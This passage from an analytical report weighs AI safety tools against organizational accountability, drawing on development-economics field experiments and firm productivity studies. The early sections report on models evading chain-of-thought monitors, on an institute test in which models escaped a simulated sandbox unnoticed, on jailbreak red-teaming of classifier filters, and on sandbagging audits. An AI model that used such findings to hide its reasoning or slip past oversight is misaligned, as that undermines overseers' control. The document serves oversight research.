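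The ceiling applies only to a particular tool, amount of effort and set of models. A lab could spend far longer than 240 person-hours on an audit, or use a stronger AI investigator. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, the training that plants them changes a small and readable part of the model.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, distinguish the claim that a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of AI from the claim that they would detect a model acting without permission. A laboratory test bears on the second claim, but it doesn't show whether a company runs the tool at all. OpenAI's replay of recorded misbehaviour has the same limit, since everyone already knew which cases deserved attention.

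### Monitoring is becoming harder

The upper limit on how well monitoring can work seems to be falling. AISI's May 2026 report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken. By December AISI had test results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

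Companies often use one AI model to check another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. This is less useful if the model can solve hard problems without writing anything. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

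AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated this weakness as reassuring, but by November OpenAI's researchers expected the reassurance to fade. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better basic training could do more without written reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could give models more control over what they wrote. The study used these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, and concluded that monitoring written reasoning will become harder as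 models improve.

In another AISI test, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The test measured what models can do when told to escape, so it does not show how often they would try in ordinary use.

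According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If that is right, accountability will also lose some of its value, because managers can't act on dangers that trigger no alert.

Some responses to a monitor's alerts could make the problem worse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that if developers used a monitor to find and patch flaws in their training tasks, repeated rounds could favour models whose written reasoning no longer revealed the flaws. A company that rewarded staff for reducing the number of alerts might make its monitor less effective while appearing to become safer. Stopping a training run in response to an alert doesn't carry the same risk, but it costs more and requires someone with the authority to order it.

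### Filters that block dangerous answers

The best-documented acting tools are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these burdens limited the first version's practical use and describes a system that needs less computing.

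The new system first checks every conversation with an activation probe. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and their combined outputs determine what the system refuses. The probe belongs to the same family of methods that performed poorly in the audits. Its task here is easier because developers have already specified what to detect, and nobody has to interpret its output before the system acts.

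Anthropic paid outside testers to attack this system and three earlier designs. In the table, "serious weakness" means an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
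| One classifier checking both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on security. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would have had roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none even if the new system were no more secure. The new system is probably more secure, but the numbers are small. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the original 0.38 per cent, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to come from something other than the new structure.

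No tester in the paid programme found a single method that got the new system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme did find such methods against the design in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a similar pattern across the industry. The institute's testers needed about 40 times as long to find a general way round a model's safeguards from one model generation to the next, with the time rising from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past some safeguards in every system they tested.

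These tests come much closer to measuring a direct effect than the audits do. A filter that blocks a request in a test will block the same request in use, whether or not anyone at the company is accountable for weapons risks. But blocking an answer may not prevent an attack, because the person asking can try another company's model, and protection varies across companies, according to the UK government announcement.

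### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent.

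This comparison is unusually clean because it tests the same model with and without the tool. The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, while the version without the tool solved 90.5 per cent, so the tool doubled the failures. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts prevented about a sixth of that rise. By this measure, the model Moonshot released is much better at hacking than its last one, though less capable than it could have been.

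The company said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent. Because this standard is relative to other models, it would permit more dangerous releases as competitors' models improved.

Cuts to an open-weight model's training data still work after release without anyone at the developer responding to alerts. But the developer can't correct a mistake then, since, as Constantin notes, companies can't recall a downloaded model. Accountability for this tool therefore has to come before release. For a filter on the company's own servers, it can also come later, because staff can repair the filter after an attack.

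### Who installs the tool and keeps it working

In these experiments, the researchers had already decided to run the tool and had found the money for it. In ordinary use, someone must accept the cost and the occasional annoyed customer, and companies differ in how far they go. A method that works well in Anthropic's tests does not make a model safer if that model doesn't use it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that when the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks and the model helped without objecting.

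Better engineering can make that decision easier. If the older classifier in the table added about as much to running costs as the original did (nearly a quarter), the new system would add less than 1 per cent. A manager under pressure to save money would then have much less reason to switch it off. A cheap, unobtrusive tool therefore partly replaces accountability, which would otherwise have to push managers to accept a large cost.

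Acting tools also need upkeep. Anthropic's researchers retested the earlier classifiers, found two kinds of attack that got past them, and designed a replacement. The tests were informing tools, and the filter improved because people responded to the results. The necessity claim therefore fails for a newly installed filter, but it becomes more plausible over several years, as attackers learn the filter's weaknesses and somebody has to care enough to fix them.

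An organization can care about safety without a formal duty. Moonshot chose to reduce its model's hacking ability, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's account of this as frank and unusual for a product launch. The decision came amid growing public fear about AI-assisted hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and two months after K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox. That pressure may have influenced the company, or its staff may have wanted to make the change anyway. The released model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so Moonshot did not have to choose between the data cuts and a competitive product. Its figures therefore don't show what it would do if it had to choose.

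## Field experiments that changed who answers for a warning

In a laboratory test of an AI safety tool, the experimenter reads every result, but workplace experiments can show what happens when nobody has to read them. In several such experiments, some people worked under a monitoring tool with consequences attached, while others worked without the tool, the consequences or both. The workers were pollution auditors, nurses, teachers and police officers. All the tools were informing tools, and none involved AI.

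The experiments cover different parts of the ideal four-group test.

| Setting | Tool | Groups compared | Did chance decide who had accountability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat, India | Pollution readings | Tool only and both | Yes |
| Nurses in Rajasthan, India | Time clocks | At first neither and both; later neither and roughly tool only | At first; officials then stopped enforcing it |
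| Teachers in Rajasthan | Cameras | Neither and both | Yes, but only together with the tool |
| Police in Washington, DC | Body cameras | With and without the tool, under the same discipline | No, it did not vary |
| Police in ten trials | Body cameras | Sites where officers chose when to record, and sites where they mostly did not | No |

### Auditors who no longer worked for the factory

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

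Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that nobody trusted the audit results. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to collect the pollution readings, so some auditors presumably didn't collect them all. The regulator thought the reports were inaccurate and gave most only a cursory review. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to end the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them.

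Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups for 2009 and 2010. The 240 factories in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. The other 233 had randomly assigned auditors, who received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

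Auditors in both groups were supposed to measure the same pollutants by the same standard procedures. The reform changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles in smoke. Repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the control group's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

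Many audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit at a factory in the reformed group than at one in the control group. Because the firms were the same, the improvement came at least partly from the terms of the job.

Even under the old system, auditors working for the factories reported some violations, although the study doesn't show whether the regulator acted on these warnings. The study's estimates imply that about 44 per cent of readings in the control group, which kept the old system, were really over the limit, and that auditors reported about 16 per cent as over the limit. In the reformed group, about 39 per cent were really over and auditors reported about 33 per cent.

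About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. Factories that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty control factories. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings, though they had reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

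The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of those where it was over ten times the limit. The reform also made reporting more honest for air pollution than for water pollution, but only water pollution, the regulator's priority, clearly fell. Honest reporting seems to have changed what factories did mainly where owners expected to be punished. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because the researchers didn't vary the penalties.

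Every factory in the experiment was supposed to have readings, so no group had accountability alone, and the experiment can't strictly establish that the two practices are complements. But an auditor can't answer for the accuracy of readings that nobody takes, so this kind of accountability probably does nothing without the tool. If so, the reform's benefit is evidence that the two are complements. The claim that accountability is necessary is harder to assess, because there is no group from which to estimate how much these factories would have polluted with no audits at all.

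The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but its timing was not random. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep a higher fee or hand some of it back to the factory, and repeat readings would do little if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. They cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

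### Nurses whose supervisors excused them

The Gujarat regulator punished at least the worst polluters. In Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, health officials announced penalties and then stopped enforcing them.

A survey in 2003 found the district's smallest government health centres closed 56 per cent of the time, usually because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) tested a remedy with a local charity, Seva Mandir. The charity gave nurses locked, password-protected time clocks to stamp a register three times a day. Health officials promised to dock the pay of any nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, and to suspend any nurse who did so for a second month.

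The charity monitored Monday attendance at 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres and left 39 others as a comparison. Field staff made separate unannounced visits to check who was there. The share of nurses they found present on Mondays changed sharply over time.

| Period | Monitored centres | Comparison centres |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

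The charity continued to collect the registers and send monthly records to the health administration, and the penalties officially remained in force. But nurses recorded more and more "exempt days", when they were supposedly working elsewhere, and their supervisors accepted these. The number of official meetings had not risen, and the extra exemptions were mostly for work in the villages, such as surveys, which nobody could check.

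Some nurses also broke their clocks, a few of which looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. They did this because nurses with broken clocks didn't have to stamp the register.

The official records showed little increase in absence because exempt days counted as attendance. Only the unannounced visits revealed how many nurses were missing. The charity also sent the district's chief health officer graphs of the rising exemptions, so the officer was warned that the monitoring was failing. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that health officials, under pressure from the nurses, found it easier to let the scheme lapse quietly than to cancel it.

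These results offer some of the best support for the claim that accountability is necessary, since the effect disappeared when officials stopped enforcing the penalties. But the estimates are imprecise. Monitoring had an estimated effect of about 3 percentage points in the second period, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 18 points to a rise of 24. The 30 per cent figure for the comparison centres comes only from September and October, because visits there began late. The later period was also not a clean test of a working tool without accountability, because of broken clocks.

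A second experiment covered centres with two nurses, where the charity monitored the one on a yearly contract. Over the whole period, field staff found her present on 47 per cent of visits in monitored centres and 32 per cent in the others. The effect lasted longer than in the first experiment but had also vanished by the end. Contract nurses may have worried more about losing their jobs, so the records could still have influenced their attendance after the formal penalties lapsed.

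J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by a research centre that runs such trials, attributes the programme's short-lived effect to supervisors' discretion over the incentives. It also notes that better attendance did not bring in more patients. An open centre had, on average, fewer than one patient at any given time. The clocks and penalties reduced absence for a few months, but the study found no improvement in anyone's health.

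### Teachers with cameras and a bonus

Seva Mandir had earlier used a similar approach in its own one-teacher village schools. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) compared 57 randomly chosen schools that received cameras in 2003 with 56 that did not. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

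Teachers without cameras earned 1,000 rupees a month regardless of attendance. A teacher with a camera who worked d days earned

500 + 50 × max(0, d − 10) rupees,

so the first ten days brought in 500 rupees altogether and each later day another 50.

Over 30 months of unannounced visits, teachers with cameras were absent 21 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for teachers without them. Pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests after a year. In another year of visits, starting in September 2006, attendance was 72 per cent in the camera schools and 61 per cent in the other schools.

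The cameras and the new pay arrived together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the cameras. The researchers used the pay formula to separate the two. A teacher who has worked five days and has only five left in the month can't work more than ten, so further work earns nothing extra, although the camera still records it. When the next month begins, each day again counts towards a bonus. Teachers who had been in that position became more likely to attend at the start of the new month, while those who had already been earning the bonus did not. If teachers had cared only about the camera, the change of month should have made no difference to either group.

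The researchers also modelled each teacher's daily choice. The value of a day off is μ + ε − P, where μ is its usual value, ε is that day's random change in value (because of an illness, for instance) and P is how much displeasing supervisors lowers the value. The teacher compares this value with the extra pay they could earn by the end of the month if they work that day. Daily photographs might raise P by making absence easier to discover, while the bonus changes only the pay.

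The researchers used data from the camera schools to estimate how strongly teachers responded to pay, then set the bonus to zero in the model. If the cameras had raised P, these teachers should still have worked more than those without cameras. One of the preferred versions of the model predicted 12.9 days of work a month, the same as the actual average in the comparison schools. Teachers with both cameras and the bonus worked about 17 days. The bonus can therefore explain the whole improvement, without any separate effect from monitoring.

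This conclusion depends on the model. Simpler versions predicted far too little work without the bonus, in one case 1.3 days a month. When the charity later changed its pay formula, the preferred versions predicted 17.8 to 20.2 days, and teachers worked 17.4. No group had cameras without the bonus, so the "tool only" result is an inference. The charity also dismissed nobody during the study, and a record of absence might have mattered more to teachers who expected to lose their jobs over it.

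Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that teachers paid to turn up might do less once they got there. Visitors found no sign of this. Teachers in both groups were about equally likely to be in the classroom, using the blackboard or talking to pupils. Teachers said in interviews that they spent little time preparing lessons, so coming to school may have been most of the effort.

The same charity worked with both nurses and teachers in the same district, but only the teachers' scheme lasted. The charity employed the teachers and calculated their pay from the photographs. Some teachers complained that a day of four hours and 55 minutes didn't count. The nurses' supervisors, however, could accept an excuse. The two groups also differed in other ways, including their employers and their political influence, so the comparison only suggests that consequences work better when they are automatic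 than when a manager must choose to impose them on colleagues.

### Police officers and the record button

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, studied 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and randomly assigned 1,189 of them to wear cameras. Over at least seven months, officers assigned cameras had 74 more documented uses of force and 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers per year than officers who were not. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the trial did not detect the better behavior that supporters of body cameras expected.

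The officers did use the cameras. Those assigned one uploaded about 665 videos a year on average, compared with 14 for the others. On 98 per cent of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video per call involving an officer assigned a camera.

Use of force and complaints did not change noticeably after the cameras arrived, either among officers who wore them or among those who didn't. This makes it less likely that the comparison hid an effect because the two groups often worked together. Yokum and colleagues also looked at force used at night, when fewer bystanders would be filming with phones that might have made the police cameras redundant, and again found no effect.

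The implications for accountability depend on what happened to officers whom the footage showed misbehaving, which the trial did not vary. If the footage rarely led to consequences, the result fits the necessity claim. If it often did, the result counts against complementarity, because the cameras added nothing measurable even with accountability in place. Residents could already complain to the police department or an independent office, so some accountability existed with or without cameras.

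Other trials had mixed results. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes a combined analysis of ten trials with 2,122 officers in eight police departments. On average, body-worn cameras had no significant effect on police use of force, but force fell at some sites and rose at others. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, examined whether officers' freedom to choose when to record explained the difference.

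The researchers grouped the sites by how closely officers had followed the trial's rules, and attributed the increases in use of force to officers' discretion. They recommended that, early in an encounter, officers turn on their cameras and tell people they are being recorded.

Cameras were assigned at random within each site, but the sites that let officers choose when to record were not chosen at random. Ariel and colleagues planned the analysis before running it, which makes it less likely that they found a pattern by searching through the data. Even so, a department where officers ignore recording rules may have weaker discipline in general. Switching on a camera in the middle of an argument may also make the argument worse, in which case the timing matters more than the discretion. The Washington trial raises a further difficulty, since officers there followed the recording rules closely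 and their use of force still didn't fall.

Reviews of the wider research have not established whether body cameras reduce police use of force. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* covered 30 studies, 26 of which measured use of force. *Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020), a summary of that review, reports no clear or consistent effects on force. Complaints could fall, possibly because encounters improved or because people reported fewer problems. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance says that limiting officers' discretion over recording may reduce force.

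The most recent review, AIR's *Effectiveness of Reform Efforts Focused on Police Use of Force and Complaints*, covers American police reforms more broadly, including cameras, training and court rulings. It found only 18 high-quality studies published between 2000 and 2021, half of them randomized. AIR (2025) calls the evidence for specific policies scant and notes that earlier reviews had mixed results or covered a single type of reform.

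### What carries over to AI companies

The Gujarat result is most relevant to who pays the assessor. If an AI company chooses and pays the people who test its models, those testers may lose future work if they report bad news. Someone other than the company could choose the testers instead, and a central fund could pay them. Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in all markets for outside audits. In every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

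Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI companies. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day. An outsider may need much longer to understand an AI company's models and internal systems. For similar cases, such as financial audits, the Gujarat researchers suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time. They also expect auditors to care more about their reputations in a market with only a few firms, but they doubted, based on recent American experience, that reputation would be enough without regulation.

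Repeat readings worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney in the same way, typically about ten days later. AI evaluations can give very different results when the method changes, as happened with Google DeepMind's two scores on the same test. A second team that got a different score might not know whether the first team had been lenient or had given the model fewer attempts. Rerunning the same test on the same model would catch invented results but would not reveal that the test itself was poor.

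Better incentives also can't make up for a lack of skill. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it far more truthfully once they were rewarded for doing so. The investigators who misidentified sandbagging models already had every incentive to get the answer right. An independent assessor using the investigators' methods might give an AI company an honest but incorrect report.

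The nurse study suggests looking closely at exemptions. An AI company might let staff run a model without the usual monitor because a job is urgent or the monitor is broken. Each exemption could be reasonable, but together they could leave much of the company's work unmonitored. A count of alerts would not reveal this, because unmonitored work produces none. The company would need to track exemptions, give someone who doesn't benefit from them the power to refuse them, and independently check a random sample of jobs.

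Automatic consequences are harder to apply to AI alerts than to teacher attendance. A photograph can usually show whether a teacher is in the classroom, but a monitor's alert about deceptive behaviour may be a false alarm, so a company that stopped every job after an alert would stop many harmless ones. It could instead pause the job automatically and require a named person to give reasons for resuming it. This would leave some room for judgement while preventing the company from ignoring the alert.

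The sums of money also differ. Fifty rupees was a twentieth of a teacher's ordinary monthly pay, and the chance to earn it again the next day was enough to change behaviour. Delaying a major AI model could cost a company far more than any bonus it might offer its safety staff. Attendance and pollution are also easy to measure repeatedly, so supervisors can learn within months whether a scheme is working. Serious AI accidents are rare, so a company could ignore warnings for years without seeing any harm.

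Gujarat's factory owners had good reason to take the regulator seriously, because it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. Paying AI evaluators from a central fund would probably make their reports more honest, but companies might not respond as the dirtiest factories did unless they expected a bad report to lead to a comparable penalty.

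## Firm data: computers with and without changes in how work is organized

By the late 1980s American companies had spent heavily on computers, yet output per hour worked had been growing slowly since the early 1970s. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists came to call this puzzle the productivity paradox.

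Paul David, an economic historian, offered an explanation in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. Many early electrified factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor, which turned the same overhead shafts and belts. This saved some power, but each machine still had to stand where a shaft could reach it. The large gains came decades later, when engineers gave machines their own motors and could arrange them in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings. An owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to rebuild it.

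According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity figures. For 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, productivity grew by less than 1.5 per cent a year, and then in 1915 the pace of growth doubled for a decade. These national figures fit David's account but can't test it, because too much else changed in the same years. Testing it requires comparing companies that had similar technology but organized their work differently.

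### More computers in the same old organization

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, found evidence that computers, reorganized work, and new products and services were complements. In 1995 and 1996 they surveyed senior personnel managers at about 400 large American companies, asking whether staff worked in self-managing teams and who decided the pace and method of their work. They matched the answers to records of each company's computers from 1987 to 1994.

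In a companion analysis of the same survey, the three economists split the companies at the median on each practice and compared their output, allowing for industry, labour and capital. For each pair of practices, the table compares each group's productivity with that of companies that scored low on both.

| Pair of practices | High on the first only | High on the second only | High on both |
|---|---|---|---|
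| Computers; decentralized work | +0.2% | +0.4% | +6.6% |
| Computers; skilled staff | −3.2% | −2.9% | +4.2% |
| Skilled staff; decentralized work | −5.2% | −4.8% | +3.7% |

The top row comes close to the ideal four-group comparison. Having more computers went with 0.2 per cent higher productivity in companies where managers kept control of decisions, and about 6.3 per cent higher productivity in companies that gave decisions to staff. Taken at face value, this is what we would expect if the necessity claim were true. But the 0.2 per cent estimate for computers alone is imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 per cent to a gain of about 4 per cent. The companies with fewer computers still had some, so the result is about having more computers than competitors.

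The economists argue that a hidden advantage, such as spare cash, can't explain why companies with one practice sometimes did worse than companies with neither. This is a good defence of the two lower rows but not of the top row, where neither practice did harm by itself. Well-run companies that tended to adopt both would produce much the same figures there. The survey also covered work organization only once, at the end of the period, so a company that counts as decentralized may have been run differently for most of it. The study noted earlier that did follow companies over time found no substantial complementarity.

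Organizational practices may also depend on one another. In *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997) compared 36 similar steel finishing lines owned by 17 companies, using data they collected by visiting 26 plants. Lines that combined incentive pay, teams, flexible jobs, employment security and training were substantially more productive than lines with narrow jobs, strict work rules and hourly pay under close supervision. The researchers' 1995 working paper reports that adopting a single practice alone had no effect.

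The lines did much the same work, so the comparison avoids many of the problems of comparing a bank with a car maker, but it doesn't test a tool. It still suggests that accountability may fail if a company adopts only part of it. If an AI company let its safety lead stop a release but paid everyone else a bonus for releasing on time, the safety lead might seldom hear about problems.

### Companies that changed owners

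Few steel lines had the full set of practices, which is odd if it worked so well. Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) reasoned that the gains should have been similar across such similar lines, so differences in adoption must have come mainly from how hard it was to change. Managers had to learn about the practices and overcome resistance from people who had long worked under the old rules. The youngest plants were considerably more likely to have adopted the new practices.

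This makes the productivity comparison less reliable, since young plants may have other advantages that researchers can't measure. The finding may also be useful to AI companies, most of which are young, because deciding who can stop a training run is probably easier before staff get used to nobody having that power.

Takeovers offer a better test, because they change the management of an existing workplace. After 1995, annual growth in output per hour rose from 1.3 to 2.2 per cent in the United States and fell from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent in Europe, although companies in both places could buy the same computers at broadly similar prices. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) asked whether the American advantage came from the country or from how its companies were managed. They studied American-owned workplaces in Britain, using 21,746 yearly observations of British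 workplaces from 1995 to 2003.

In industries that use information technology (IT) intensively, such as retail and wholesale, 10 per cent more IT per worker was associated with about 0.5 per cent higher productivity at American-owned workplaces, compared with about 0.1 per cent at workplaces with British or other non-American owners. The method compares each workplace with itself over time, so a permanent advantage such as a good location can't explain the difference.

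Bloom and colleagues found no sign that American companies had bought workplaces that already used computers unusually well. Before a takeover, the workplaces American companies later bought got no more from their computers than those other companies bought. The advantage appeared only two to three years after the American takeover, and takeovers by other multinationals brought no similar change. The evidence for the change is only suggestive, since chance alone would produce a before-and-after difference that large about one time in ten.

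In a separate survey of firms in seven European countries, American companies scored higher on "people management" (how a company promotes, rewards, hires and fires), and these practices accounted for most of their greater benefit from IT. People management is close to the incentives part of organizational accountability. Bloom and colleagues claim only that the American practices were different and complemented IT, not that they were better in general.

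The study also counts against the necessity claim, because workplaces without American owners still gained something from computers. In industries that relied less on IT, computers helped about equally whoever the owner was, so American management did not noticeably increase the benefit.

### Software that measures staff

The nearest equivalent to combining a safety tool with accountability is combining software that measures employees' performance with pay that depends on the results. The software can show a manager who is doing well, but it doesn't change anyone's pay by itself. *Three-Way Complementarities* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2012) uses 11 years of data on when 189 firms adopted software for managing staff, and a survey of whether they also paid for performance and practised "HR analytics", the analysis of data about employees.

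NYU Stern's *New Research Offers 3-Part Solution to Increase Worker Productivity*, a press release about the study, reports that adopting the software was associated with 6 per cent higher productivity, and adopting all three parts with 16 per cent. The 6 per cent appears to be an average across all firms that adopted the software, including those with the other two parts, so it probably overstates the effect of the software alone. The researchers considered the estimates quite large and suspected that other practices missing from their data contributed to them.

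*Testing Three-Way Complementarities*, an earlier version with 90 firms, found that the software had "little benefit when adopted alone". The published version covered roughly twice as many firms, and its abstract says the software had "less benefit". The earlier wording comes close to the claim that the software helps only when combined with other changes, while the later wording supports only the weaker claim that it helps more when combined with them.

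Productivity rose when firms started using the software, sometimes years after they bought it. This timing makes it unlikely that firms were simply buying software because they were already doing well. But the rise could still be due to a new management team that started using the software and fixed several other problems in the same year.

The earlier version also attributes the whole complementary effect to performance pay attracting better employees, rather than making existing ones work harder. An AI company that rewarded people for acting on warnings might similarly attract careful staff. If they came from rivals, those rivals would become less careful, and the industry would gain less than the first company's record suggested.

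### Why productivity can fall before it rises

A new technology often reduces a company's output before it brings any benefit. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the company takes 10 of them off production to redesign the work around a new machine. Output falls to 90 units, so productivity appears to fall by 10 per cent. When those 10 return after the redesign, the company makes 115 units a day. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because, on a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above where it started.

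Part of the dip can be an accounting error. The statistics include the wages of the 10 workers but leave out the new methods they are developing, which are an investment. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the company benefits from the unrecorded investment.

Factories that adopted AI seem to have suffered losses as well. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two government surveys of American manufacturers, for 2017 and 2021. The AI includes systems such as cameras that check finished products for defects. A one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's use of AI was associated with 1.33 per cent lower productivity. Plants that adopted AI also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs.

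McElheran and colleagues estimated a loss of about 44 per cent using a second method, meant to account for hidden differences between plants. That estimate applies to businesses on the margin of adopting AI whose decision depended on having the right skills, and the researchers don't regard it as typical. Using the same method, they found that labour productivity was 40 per cent higher at plants that didn't use AI but belonged to companies that used it elsewhere, so the loss at one plant may partly reflect gains at another. The Census Bureau's abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* describes the evidence as causal, but the December 2025 abstract doesn't use that word.

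Early adopters that survived later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. The figures for later growth leave out businesses that closed during the dip, so they overstate the average adopter's growth.

Older plants lost the most productivity. About half of their loss was tied to abandoning structured management practices that had previously worked and could have complemented the technology. An AI company could make the same mistake by installing an automated monitor and letting its human reviewers move to other jobs.

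Well-organized plants were also more likely to adopt AI. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), the same researchers report that 22.8 per cent of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021. Earlier productivity did not predict AI use, which eases the concern that adopters were simply the most successful plants. Structured management of production did predict it, so fewer badly organized plants used AI, which makes it harder to learn what AI does by itself.

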